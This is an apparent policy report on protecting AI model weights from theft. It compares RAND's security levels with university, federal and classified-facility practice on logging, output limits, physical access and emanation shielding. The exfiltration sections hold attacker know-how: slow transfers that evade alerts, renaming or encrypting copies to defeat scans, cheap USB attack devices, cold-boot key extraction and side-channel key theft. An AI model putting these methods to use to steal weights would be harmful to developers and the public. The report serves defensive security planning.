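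Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether accelerators that meet these requirements will be available in time. Their target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, and security features take years to develop. A manufacturer has to include them before it sends the design to the factory, so a buyer who waits until a chip is on sale is too late to influence its design.

Researchers have developed some of the missing protections. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 design, an owner does not have to trust the server's main processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory and checks that operations run in an approved order. This check is meant to stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations to extract the weights.

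An AI company could address the second problem without waiting for a manufacturer. It could merge many small operations into a few larger programs, verify that these cannot leak weights separately or together, and allow nothing else to run. This would take more engineering work, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether it is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into how models work. The company would also still depend on the manufacturer for tamper protection.

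In 2024, RAND proposed another kind of device, similar to a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which banks and internet authorities keep their most important cryptographic keys, but able to hold a whole model. It would process queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would make it impossible to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing version. A company serving millions of users would need many of them.

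Even if suitable accelerators arrive, buyers will have to check that they work as promised. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips block the server from protected memory, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware. These tests can catch missing or badly made features, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor added during manufacturing and designed to stay inactive until it receives a secret signal.

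## Would anyone notice the weights leaving?

A thief who has tampered with a chip or recruited an administrator still has to get the weights out of the facility. For a large model, that means moving about a terabyte of data. Such a transfer would stand out on an office network, but many supercomputers routinely send and receive files of that size.

### What each level requires

At SL1, a log shows which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, RAND wants a record of all direct access to the weights, and of every interaction with code that can reach them or with code or settings that affect their security. No one can edit existing log entries. The organisation must also either block unauthorised copies of the weights or regularly search its network for them.

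SL3 requires security staff to review samples of the traffic entering and leaving the systems that hold the weights. Software also checks for anomalies such as a jump in throughput, very long connections or large amounts of output that is not readable text. When it monitors queries to the model, it has to add up each user's activity over many sessions, because a thief could keep every session small, and activity across all users, because one attacker could control many accounts. Staff frequently compare the software that protects the weights with a secured reference copy, called a gold image, to find unauthorised changes.

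SL4 monitoring is designed for an attacker who can tamper with it. Logs might pass through a one-way data diode to a separate isolated network, so that even someone with full control of the original server could not alter them. The alert rule is also much stricter, since any communication outside a small set of well-understood uses triggers an alert until staff have explained it. The review delay for access code and the hardware-enforced output limit also begin at this level.

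### Why supercomputers log least where the weights are

In their draft overlay for supercomputers, Guo and colleagues recommend the most detailed logging in the management zone, followed by the access zone, with the storage and computing zones given the lowest priority. Weights spend nearly all their time on disk in the storage zone or in memory in the computing zone. The final overlay may word this differently.

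The low priority has an engineering reason. When a job starts on 1,000 nodes and each node opens the same 500 files, logging every opening produces half a million records, most of them duplicates. Writing and sending them takes computing capacity away from research. Many compute nodes also have no disks of their own, so they cannot store logs if the central logging service fails. Guo and colleagues therefore advise operators to remove duplicates and to consider recording fewer kinds of event where the risk is tolerable.

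This order of priority suits an operator mainly worried about losing control of the machine, since an attacker in the management zone can take over everything else. It is less suitable for protecting model weights, because someone using a researcher's stolen account can copy a model without entering the management zone. The access zone's logs would show a login and a large transfer, but only detailed logs from the other two zones would show which files the account had read.

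A laboratory could fix much of this without logging everything. The draft tells operators to increase logging according to risk, so they could record every file opening in one project's folder but not in the rest of the storage zone. That would meet much of the SL2 logging requirement for those files, but it would not cover copies already moved to another folder.

### Why nobody scans the whole file system

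Stray copies are hard to find because the storage is so large. A file system that holds 10 petabytes and can read 100 gigabytes a second would take about 28 hours to read in full, and the scan would leave no capacity for research jobs. By then, many of the files would have changed. If several nodes each scanned the shared storage, they would also read the same data repeatedly. Guo and colleagues conclude that periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible.

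The draft recommends monitoring programs as they run instead. Where many nodes are identical, staff can scan one of them, or the single system image that diskless nodes load when they start. The draft also relies on malware scanners on users' own computers to check data before it reaches the supercomputer. These measures help find malicious software, but a stray copy of a model is not malware, so a malware scanner would not flag it.

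Searching by file name and size would be much faster than reading every file, because the file system stores that information separately from the files' contents. The search should find a copy that a careless researcher left in a personal folder, but a thief could defeat it by renaming, splitting or encrypting the file. Preventing copying is a more reliable way to meet the SL2 requirement.

Integrity checks are limited too. They compare a file with a known good version, which doesn't exist for research data that changes every hour. The draft therefore applies the relevant control only to system software, firmware and system information, not to software that users install or information they manage. It also says that regular checks of an entire parallel file system are infeasible.

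This conflicts with SL3 less than it first appears to, because RAND wants gold-image checks only on software relevant to the security of the weights. A centre can run these checks on its login servers and scheduler. But on a shared cluster, the program that reads the weights is usually the research team's own code, which the draft excludes. Even a perfect integrity check would not detect someone copying the weights, because copying a file does not alter it.

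### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time needed to steal a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection. The table gives the time for a one-terabyte model and for a compressed 250-gigabyte version. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would copy only four bits of each weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size.

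| Speed of transfer | Full model, 1 terabyte | Four-bit version, 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second, a fast research link | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 3 years | About 10 months |
| 1.6 kilobytes a second, RAND's example for SL4 | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for SL3 | 285 years | 71 years |

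At full speed, the transfer would finish before anyone could read an alert. A thief could instead send one megabyte a second, less than 0.01% of the link's capacity. The theft would then take less than two weeks and would hardly change the traffic graph.

Ordinary research traffic makes both methods hard to spot. A climate group may send several terabytes to a partner institution in an afternoon, and a new project can double a centre's traffic overnight. Sharing models can also be routine, as Guo and Tomlinson note that storage systems in AI data centres may exchange models with outside parties. An alarm set at one terabyte would therefore sound constantly at many centres, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

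Large flows can also overwhelm the monitoring tools that companies use on their office networks. Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original continues, to avoid slowing transfers. The tool can then raise an alert only after the data has passed. Because researchers usually encrypt their transfers, inspection would reveal the addresses, timing and volume but not the contents.

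A centre is more likely to notice the weights leaving if it monitors the weights rather than the network link. A 400-gigabyte transfer is weak evidence of theft by itself, but it warrants a phone call if the same account has just read every file of a model for the first time. The centre needs storage logs to connect the two events, and the draft gives those logs low priority.

### Detection and prevention

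The victim of a data theft can usually limit the damage. A bank can cancel stolen card numbers, and a company can reset stolen passwords. The owner of a stolen model cannot disable the copy, because the thief can run it on any suitable machine and make more copies.

Discovering a theft afterwards is still useful because the owner can close the route before the next model is ready, warn the government and look for signs of misuse. A log may identify the thief, and employees may be less likely to steal if they know someone reviews it. For this reason, RAND wants staff to know that the organisation monitors their interactions with the weights. But detecting a theft protects the weights only if someone can interrupt the transfer.

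An output limit gives defenders time to interrupt a transfer of the weights. At one megabyte a second, a team that notices the transfer after a day can stop it before a tenth of the file has left. At 100 gigabits a second, the whole file would have left by then, and the team could only investigate.

The longer a theft takes to detect, the lower the transfer limit must be. The CIA did not discover the theft of its hacking tools until the following year. In a year, a thief limited to 10 kilobytes a second could take about 315 gigabytes, more than the four-bit version of a one-terabyte model. Under the SL4 limit, the thief could take about 50 gigabytes in the same time.

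### The dispute over output limits

RAND's experts disagreed both about how well output limits work and about how much they disrupt legitimate work.

A limit on how fast data can leave slows a theft without having to recognise it. An anomaly detector can miss a method that nobody has seen before, but a slow cable delays both a disgruntled employee and a foreign agency's newest malware. At SL4, RAND wants these limits to be physical, so that an attacker who takes over the server cannot switch them off. Legitimate work can fit within such a limit, because a researcher who asks a model questions receives only a few kilobytes of text, while the model itself is hundreds of millions of times larger.

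However, a limit on the transfer rate does nothing about a second copy on an unprotected server or a disk that someone carries out of the building. Many frontier models are also divided into specialised sections, called experts, and RAND accepts that a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends setting the limit as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The method might stop working altogether if much smaller models became dangerous, because a thief could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in under 12 days even at 10 kilobytes a second.

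Exceptions can also defeat an output limit if they allow too much data per account or cover too many accounts. In one of its examples for SL3, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. A single researcher would need about 21 years to take the four-bit version of a one-terabyte model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in five months.

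The effect of an output cap on legitimate use depends heavily on what the facility does. RAND's example for SL4 caps output from a protected system at 5% of the size of the weights per year, across all its connections. For a one-terabyte model, that allows 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens, a second. That is enough for about ten people to receive answers at once, at 40 tokens a second each, and perhaps a few times as many if the system compressed the text. A public service with a million simultaneous users would send out a terabyte, the size of the whole model, in under two hours.

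The opponents therefore have a strong case against a limit this strict for a company that sells access to its model. RAND says setting the figure requires more research. The supporters have the better case at a facility where a small team trains or tests a model and needs only text and measurements back. A shared supercomputer has both kinds of users, so it would need a separate, slow connection for the weights, as in the weight enclaves of the SL5 outline.

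Low output limits also make thefts harder to investigate. If a theft takes three years and the operator deletes logs after one, most of the evidence will be gone by the time the transfer ends. A facility that relies on an output limit should keep the logs for that connection much longer than usual. This would cost little, since a connection that carries so little data produces few records.

### University security teams

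There seem to be no published figures on how many security staff university computing centres employ. To keep one person on duty at all hours, a centre needs at least four full-time employees, and more to cover holidays and illness. A small cluster team that also installs software and helps researchers is unlikely to manage this alone.

A university can buy or share round-the-clock network monitoring. OmniSOC, a security operations centre based at Indiana University, provides it for several universities. RAND accepts an outside team at SL2 if it is qualified and always available, so a university could meet that requirement without hiring a night shift. The outside analysts would still need someone at the computing centre who could tell them whether an unusual transfer was legitimate.

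At a university with 10,000 employees, the SL3 minimum of 5% of all staff would mean a security team of 500. RAND wrote the rule for AI companies, and a fairer test for a university would count only the staff of the computing centre. The centre would still need at least two dozen security specialists, and few centres are likely to have that many. The team must also include someone with practical experience of attacks at the level of a capable state, and such people are expensive to hire.

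University rules may not require a cluster to keep detailed logs. The University of California's *Event Logging Standard* generally excludes research computing unless it involves data at Protection Level 3 or higher, though a contract, a regulation or a security officer's decision can still bring a system under the standard. If nobody has classified a model's weights at Level 3 or higher, the standard may not apply to the machine that holds them.

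Controlled enclaves have firmer obligations under SP 800-171, which requires them to keep and review logs, protect the logs from unauthorised changes, and monitor incoming and outgoing traffic for signs of attack. It does not specify staffing levels or response times. CMMC Level 3 also requires a 24-hour security operations centre, but no university is known to hold that level.

Past incidents suggest that an intrusion can be more than a single centre can handle. In May 2020, several European supercomputing centres took their machines offline after intruders entered with stolen logins. Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing* reports that the attacks gave new momentum to NIST's working group on supercomputer security. At some of the centres the intruders mined cryptocurrency, which is fairly easy to notice because it keeps processors busy, while copying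 a file leaves far less trace.

### Federal logging rules

Federal agencies have had specific logging rules since 2021, when OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-21-31. It defined four levels of logging maturity and required agencies to reach the highest within two years. It also required them to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18.

Most agencies missed the deadline. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that only three of the 23 agencies it examined had reached the top grade by August. Three were at the basic grade, and the other 17 were below it. Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical problems with logging, among other things. A FISMA-moderate system could therefore have a valid authorisation while its agency's logging was officially rated "not effective".

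The government has since withdrawn the memorandum. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) replaced it on 22 May with rules that give agencies more freedom to decide what to log. The new memorandum acknowledges that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that at least one analyst feared the change could do harm.

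The draft overlay refers supercomputer operators to M-21-31 and its accompanying guide for logging priorities. NIST released the final version on 4 May, 18 days before the withdrawal. If that version kept the references, the withdrawal made them out of date.

The new minimum requirements would help investigators reconstruct a theft of weights. Agencies must be able to tell which identity performed an operation, which items it accessed, where a connection went, and how much data an incident affected. They must also generate automatic alerts for unusual user activity. The rules cover systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, so they should apply to unclassified machines at the national laboratories.

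The table shows some of the targets for each system. A system's overall grade is the lowest that it achieves in any area.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Required events that produce alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% |
| How long logs stay retrievable | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Deadline after CISA publishes its technical guide | 120 days | 180 days | 320 days |

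CISA's guide was due by 20 August 2026. Even if the agency published it on time, the first deadline would fall on 18 December and the Level 3 deadline in July 2027. Until then, an assessor cannot assume that a federal system meets even the lowest grade.

The targets also leave gaps that matter for weights. A system can reach Level 1 with logs from half of its equipment, and the other half might include the storage servers. Vought requires logs to be searchable for six months, but the Level 3 target is only three months, so a system could reach Level 3 without meeting that basic requirement. CISA's guide is to emphasise high-impact systems and those the government designates as high-value assets, so a moderate-impact supercomputer could be left until later unless its owner recognised the value of a frontier model.

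The old and new memoranda mainly cover recording and investigating events. Neither requires a limit on outgoing data, nor does the moderate baseline. Better logging would bring a federal system closer to SL2 and parts of SL3, but stopping a theft would still depend on someone acting before the transfer finished.

### Monitoring on classified networks

The new logging rules exclude national security systems, which have their own requirements, many of them not public. A 2014 directive from the Committee on National Security Systems describes how agencies should monitor users of classified networks. The monitoring tools must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, track copies of files and examine data that users import or export. Few universities would accept this level of surveillance of researchers. A 2022 presidential memorandum also required agencies to report compromises of national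 security systems to the National Security Agency, whose analysts have far more experience of foreign intelligence operations than a university or most companies could hire.

An isolated network also makes monitoring easier. Data can leave only through a few approved routes, and staff record each transfer, so they should notice a file of several hundred gigabytes. On an open cluster, it would be one of many large files. The advantage is smaller if users also regularly export large simulation results from the machine, as they may from Venado.

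The public record does not show how well this monitoring works. Snowden and Schulte both stole classified material from networks with much stricter rules than any university's, although the government has since tightened its monitoring. Published documents also do not show how many people watch the classified networks at the weapons laboratories, or how quickly they respond to an alert.

An AI company that wanted to place a model at any of these facilities could ask to test whether staff would notice the weights being copied out. At SL4, RAND expects an organisation to make regular attempts to steal its own weights, some automated and some by hand. A simple version needs only a dummy file the size of the model and an ordinary researcher's account. Someone copies the file to an outside server, first at full speed and then slowly over several weeks, and the company records how much has left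 before anyone at the facility contacts it about the transfer.

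## Could an attacker reach the machines or read their signals?

Network monitoring does not detect a thief who carries the weights out of the building. A one-terabyte model compressed to 250 gigabytes fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An intruder who cannot copy the weights might plant a device that lets someone else copy them later. A spy may not even need to enter, because a computer's radio emissions, sound and power fluctuations can reveal what it is processing.

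### How intruders get in

Some of the break-ins that RAND lists took little technical skill. Thieves posing as night cleaners once fitted keystroke recorders to machines in the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to take hundreds of millions of pounds. Any service whose staff can enter a computer room gives an attacker the same opportunity. A foreign agency can also hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to its own staff.

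Physical attacks can use cheap equipment, such as an $80 USB drive that enters commands as if it were a keyboard, or a $180 cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Encryption is only a partial defence, because a hidden recorder can capture the password when an authorised user next logs in. An intruder can also freeze a computer's memory chips with liquid nitrogen, which preserves their contents long enough to extract the encryption keys.

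Other attackers use force. In 2007, robbers overpowered the guard at a Chicago data centre and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. RAND expects few attackers to attempt a military raid, because it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation.

Electronic security systems also have flaws. Hackers once gained access to about 150,000 cameras made by Verkada, including some in jails and Tesla factories. An intruder with that access could find blind spots or switch cameras off. SL4 reduces this risk by requiring human guards as well as electronic systems on every route to the weights.

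### Physical measures at each level

The table shows the main physical measures that each level adds. RAND gives the frequencies as examples.

| Level | Entry | Devices | Emanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guarded data centre; restricted and logged visits | Training never to plug in an unknown cable or drive | None |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas; hourly sweeps for intruders | Monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices | None |
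| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route; a log of every entry | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area | Separate room, away from windows and thin shared walls |
| SL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone | Weekly inspections for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables | Protection comparable to a SCIF's |

A company can meet the SL2 requirement for its data centre by using a standard cloud provider. At SL3, it must run physical security itself or hire a high-end security firm, instead of relying on the building's owner. It must also test that security by having people try to break in.

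The SL4 entry rule is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule, because even two authorised people together need further approval to reach the machines. The organisation's hardware must also have its own room, so a locked cage in a hall shared with other companies is not enough. Staff remove unneeded cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and can fill the USB ports with epoxy, so an intruder who gets past the guards has fewer ways to connect to the machines.

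Banning phones prevents photography and also keeps phone microphones away from keyboards. RAND cites a 2023 paper in which researchers recorded typing with a phone's microphone and identified passwords with high probability. A spy who hacked an employee's phone could therefore learn a password without the employee knowing.

### What a computer's signals reveal

Security specialists call these unintended signals "emanations", and TEMPEST is the US government's name for the problem and its countermeasures. American officials have known about the problem since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on it did not appear until 1985.

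In a well-documented 2016 attack, the computer scientist Daniel Genkin and colleagues stole a decryption key from a laptop in the next room. They sent the laptop a specially chosen encrypted message and used an antenna to record the laptop's radio emissions through the wall as it decrypted the message. The signal varied slightly with the calculations, which depended on the key. A few seconds of recording were enough to work out the whole key. According to RAND, the equipment cost about $3,000.

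To steal weights this way, an attacker would need an antenna close to the right machine, detailed knowledge of its software and a way to make it use the key repeatedly. In a data centre, the signal would also be mixed with those of hundreds of similar servers. Even with the key, the attacker would have to get the encrypted weights separately, for example from a stolen backup disk.

Many experts think it is infeasible to steal a whole model through emanations, because the signals carry so little information. An attacker who could read 20 bits a second would need 13 seconds to copy a 256-bit encryption key, but more than 3,000 years to copy a 250-gigabyte model. Facilities therefore need to protect the machines that handle keys and passwords at least as carefully as those that store the weights.

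RAND considers GPUs and other AI accelerators more vulnerable than older equipment because they are relatively new, and says their temperature, sound or power use may reveal information about model weights. At SL5, the time a model takes to respond must not depend on the values of its weights. Some SL5 systems also add noise and delays to their outside connections to make the remaining signals harder to interpret.

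RAND's experts disagreed more about side channels, such as emanations, than about most other attacks, so a lack of shielding is weaker evidence of poor security than an unlocked machine room. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations except for classified settings.

### University machine rooms

Few universities seem to publish the security rules for their machine rooms. The most detailed public rules are in the Alliance Federation's *Physical Security of Data Centres Standard* (2024), which covers the data centres that host Canada's shared academic computing systems.

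The walls of these rooms must run from the floor to the ceiling slab, and the doors must lock. The centre must log entries and escort anyone without authorisation. It must also cover the equipment with cameras and keep the recordings for at least 30 days. These rules come close to SL2, although they do not require guards on site.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that centres restrict public access to the outer perimeter, lock the racks in shared rooms and log equipment that enters or leaves. SL3 requires two barriers on every route from public areas.

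The standard also allows up to an hour for someone to respond to a break-in. An intruder could pull the disks from a server and leave within minutes, so with a response that slow, the alarm would mainly help investigators afterwards. The standard recommends shielding as good practice against electronic interference. Shielding can also weaken outgoing signals, but the standard sets no performance level for it.

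No common standard of this kind applies to open university clusters in the United States. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 sets six physical security requirements for a controlled enclave, including limiting access to authorised people, escorting visitors and keeping entry logs, but none covers emanations.

University buildings often have several uses, so a machine room may be in the basement of a teaching building, where students can walk up to the room's outer door. A second locked door would meet part of SL3, but classrooms on the other side of a thin wall would be a problem at SL4. Visitor tours are compatible with SL2 and SL3 if staff escort and log the visitors. At SL4, visitors would have to leave their phones behind or stay well away from the machines.

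Some universities keep their computers in a shared or rented data centre, such as the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which houses machines for Harvard, MIT and other universities. A purpose-built site can have better guards and locks than a campus basement. But tenants who share a hall would need a separate room for their machines to meet SL4, and those who rely on the landlord's security might not meet SL3.

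### What the moderate baseline requires

NIST's moderate baseline covers the building better than the computer inside it. It includes controls on who may enter the facility (PE-2 and PE-3), visitor records (PE-8), and intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment (PE-6(1)). If they work, these controls meet much of what SL2 requires of a data centre.

Two controls on the spaces that contain the computer appear only in the high baseline. PE-3(1) requires separate authorisation to enter those spaces, in addition to the checks at the facility entrance, and PE-6(4) requires separate monitoring of them. Without these controls, a laboratory could treat a whole building as the facility, check badges at the front door and leave its machine room open to everyone who works there. It would meet the moderate baseline but not SL3, which requires two barriers.

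No baseline includes PE-19, the control on emanations, so even a laboratory that upgraded its system from moderate to high would have to add that protection separately. The high baseline does include PE-18, which requires the operator to place equipment where intruders have less opportunity to reach it. That could help with the SL4 rules on windows and shared walls, but PE-18 does not specifically require protection against eavesdropping.

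National laboratories often exceed these minimums. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, for instance, have armed guards because of their nuclear work. An unclassified supercomputer benefits from those guards only if it is inside the area they protect, and laboratories may put open research machines elsewhere so visiting scientists can reach them easily.

### How the government approves a secure room

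ICD 705 governs secure rooms called SCIFs, and the detailed rules for building them are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

Approval of a SCIF begins before construction. In the Navy, according to its construction command (NAVFAC, 2022), an official first confirms that the work needs a SCIF and that no existing one would do. The unit then appoints a site security manager, who plans how to keep the construction secure, because a spy could otherwise hide a microphone in a wall before anyone moved in. The manager also completes several checklists, including one on TEMPEST.

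ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* asks for a scale drawing of the site. If the room is on a military base or a company campus with a 24-hour guard force, the applicant must also give the distance from the building to the boundary in each direction. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a room 300 metres inside a guarded fence may need less shielding than one that shares a wall with another tenant.

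A specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the risk and advises on shielding, so shielding varies from room to room. Ordinary ICD 705 construction does not block radio signals as well as rooms built to NSA 94-106, the National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures, according to In Compliance Magazine. An accredited SCIF may therefore have little shielding if reviewers judged the risk low.

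Alarm rules are more uniform. According to Thiergart and colleagues' summary, guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock all sensitive material in approved safes when they leave, and within five if they leave it out. A running supercomputer can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit would probably apply to a machine holding weights. The Canadian academic standard allows 60 minutes. SL5 also requires several armed guards at the room at all times, which the alarm rules do not necessarily require.

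*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes the 2025 update to ICD 705 as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, with significant additions on radio and electromagnetic threats. Many contractors had been planning to comply by about 2028. But according to the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, a memo of 4 May 2026 removed the planning mechanism behind that date and left the 2021 specifications (version 1.5.1) in force. A room accredited today may therefore lack the newer protections against electronic eavesdropping.

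### Red Zones in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues apply many of these rules to AI companies. Every system with network access to SL5-protected information must be inside a Red Zone, a secure area built to the applicable parts of ICD 705. Areas with no network path to that information are Black Zones, and one building can contain both.

The Red Zone requirements would apply to offices as well as data centres. A researcher in San Francisco who uses the isolated network would have to work in a Red Zone, even if the model were running in another state. The room would have no wireless devices and normally no windows. Its walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing that people outside could not understand a conversation inside. This could be one of the most expensive parts of the standard for a company whose staff are used to working from laptops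 at home.

Red Zones also need radio shielding and equipment that stops signals from escaping along power lines. The racks that process protected models have their own shielded enclosures. Cables carrying traffic from these racks out of the Red Zone, even encrypted traffic, run through hardened conduits with alarms, so an intruder would struggle to tap or cut them unnoticed.

The company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the standard, whereas a government official accredits a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Their doubt is reasonable because the certifier works for the company, which would have to pay for repairs or delay a project if the room failed.

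### Unresolved design questions

Version 0.1 leaves open which TEMPEST class Red Zones should meet. The appropriate class depends on how close an eavesdropper could get. NATO's scheme, for example, has classes for eavesdroppers roughly one metre, 20 metres and 100 metres away. A data centre on a large guarded site might need only the weakest class, while an office in a city tower with other tenants on the floor above might need the strictest.

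Thiergart and colleagues have also not decided how strong the shielding around racks should be, or whether the most sensitive machines need their own racks, rooms or buildings. These decisions would greatly affect the design. Modern AI racks use so much power that many need liquid cooling, and signals could leak wherever a pipe or cable enters a shielded enclosure.

A data centre normally runs power, cooling and fire suppression for the whole site, so technicians for the Black Zone could have access to equipment that the Red Zone depends on. Electrical wiring can also carry signals out of the Red Zone. Hackers can get in through building systems, as they did when they used the heating and air-conditioning system to enter the network of the American retailer Target. Giving each Red Zone its own power, cooling and fire suppression equipment would reduce these risks but would cost more and take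 up space.

How to train one model across several sites is an open question. If nobody finds a practical method, a company would have to fit the whole training run inside one very large Red Zone.

Cost alone would probably not rule out building a data hall as a SCIF. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average price of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At those rates, a 100,000-square-foot hall would cost $35 million to $100 million, far less than the billions a large cluster of accelerators costs. The estimate is rough, because most SCIFs are offices and a data hall needs much more power and cooling.

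### Existing buildings and new ones

The table compares the three kinds of facility and shows which measures an operator could add to a finished building. The university column is based on the Canadian standard, and the classified column is based on a SCIF.

| Measure | University centre | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility | In a finished building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry and visitor log (SL2) | Required | Required | Required | Easy to add |
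| Two barriers on every route (SL3) | Outer perimeter recommended | Not required | Usually has several layers | Often possible with new doors |
| Phone ban (SL4) | Photography needs permission | Not in the baseline | Normal practice | Easy to add, but inconvenient |
| Separate room away from windows (SL4) | Window coverings recommended | Not in the baseline | Normal practice | Depends on the layout |
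| Shielding comparable to a SCIF's (SL5) | Good practice, with no set performance | Not in the baseline | Depends on the TEMPEST review | Major building work |

Most of the SL2 and SL3 measures depend on staff, locks and routines, so a university or laboratory could introduce them within months. It could start weekly device inspections just as quickly, although these are an SL5 measure. The main cost would be paying people to do the work indefinitely.

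Shielding is different because one gap can let signals through. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* explains that if a room fails its test, builders may have to strip off drywall, add layers of metal foil and fit waveguides, which are metal channels that let air through but block radio waves. Adamo sells this kind of work, but its claim that shielding costs more after construction is plausible. In a working data centre, the operator might also have to shut down the machines while builders open the walls.

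Shielded racks may offer a compromise, since an operator can install them in an existing hall without rebuilding it. They would suit a university or laboratory that needed to protect only a few machines. But the racks do not protect the screens and keyboards in researchers' offices or prevent someone from planting a device in the cables outside.

A company that rents its data centre has less control, because the landlord must agree to structural work and may serve other tenants from the same power and cooling systems. If the company expects to need a Red Zone, it should negotiate for the space, separate utilities and the right to alter walls before signing the lease.
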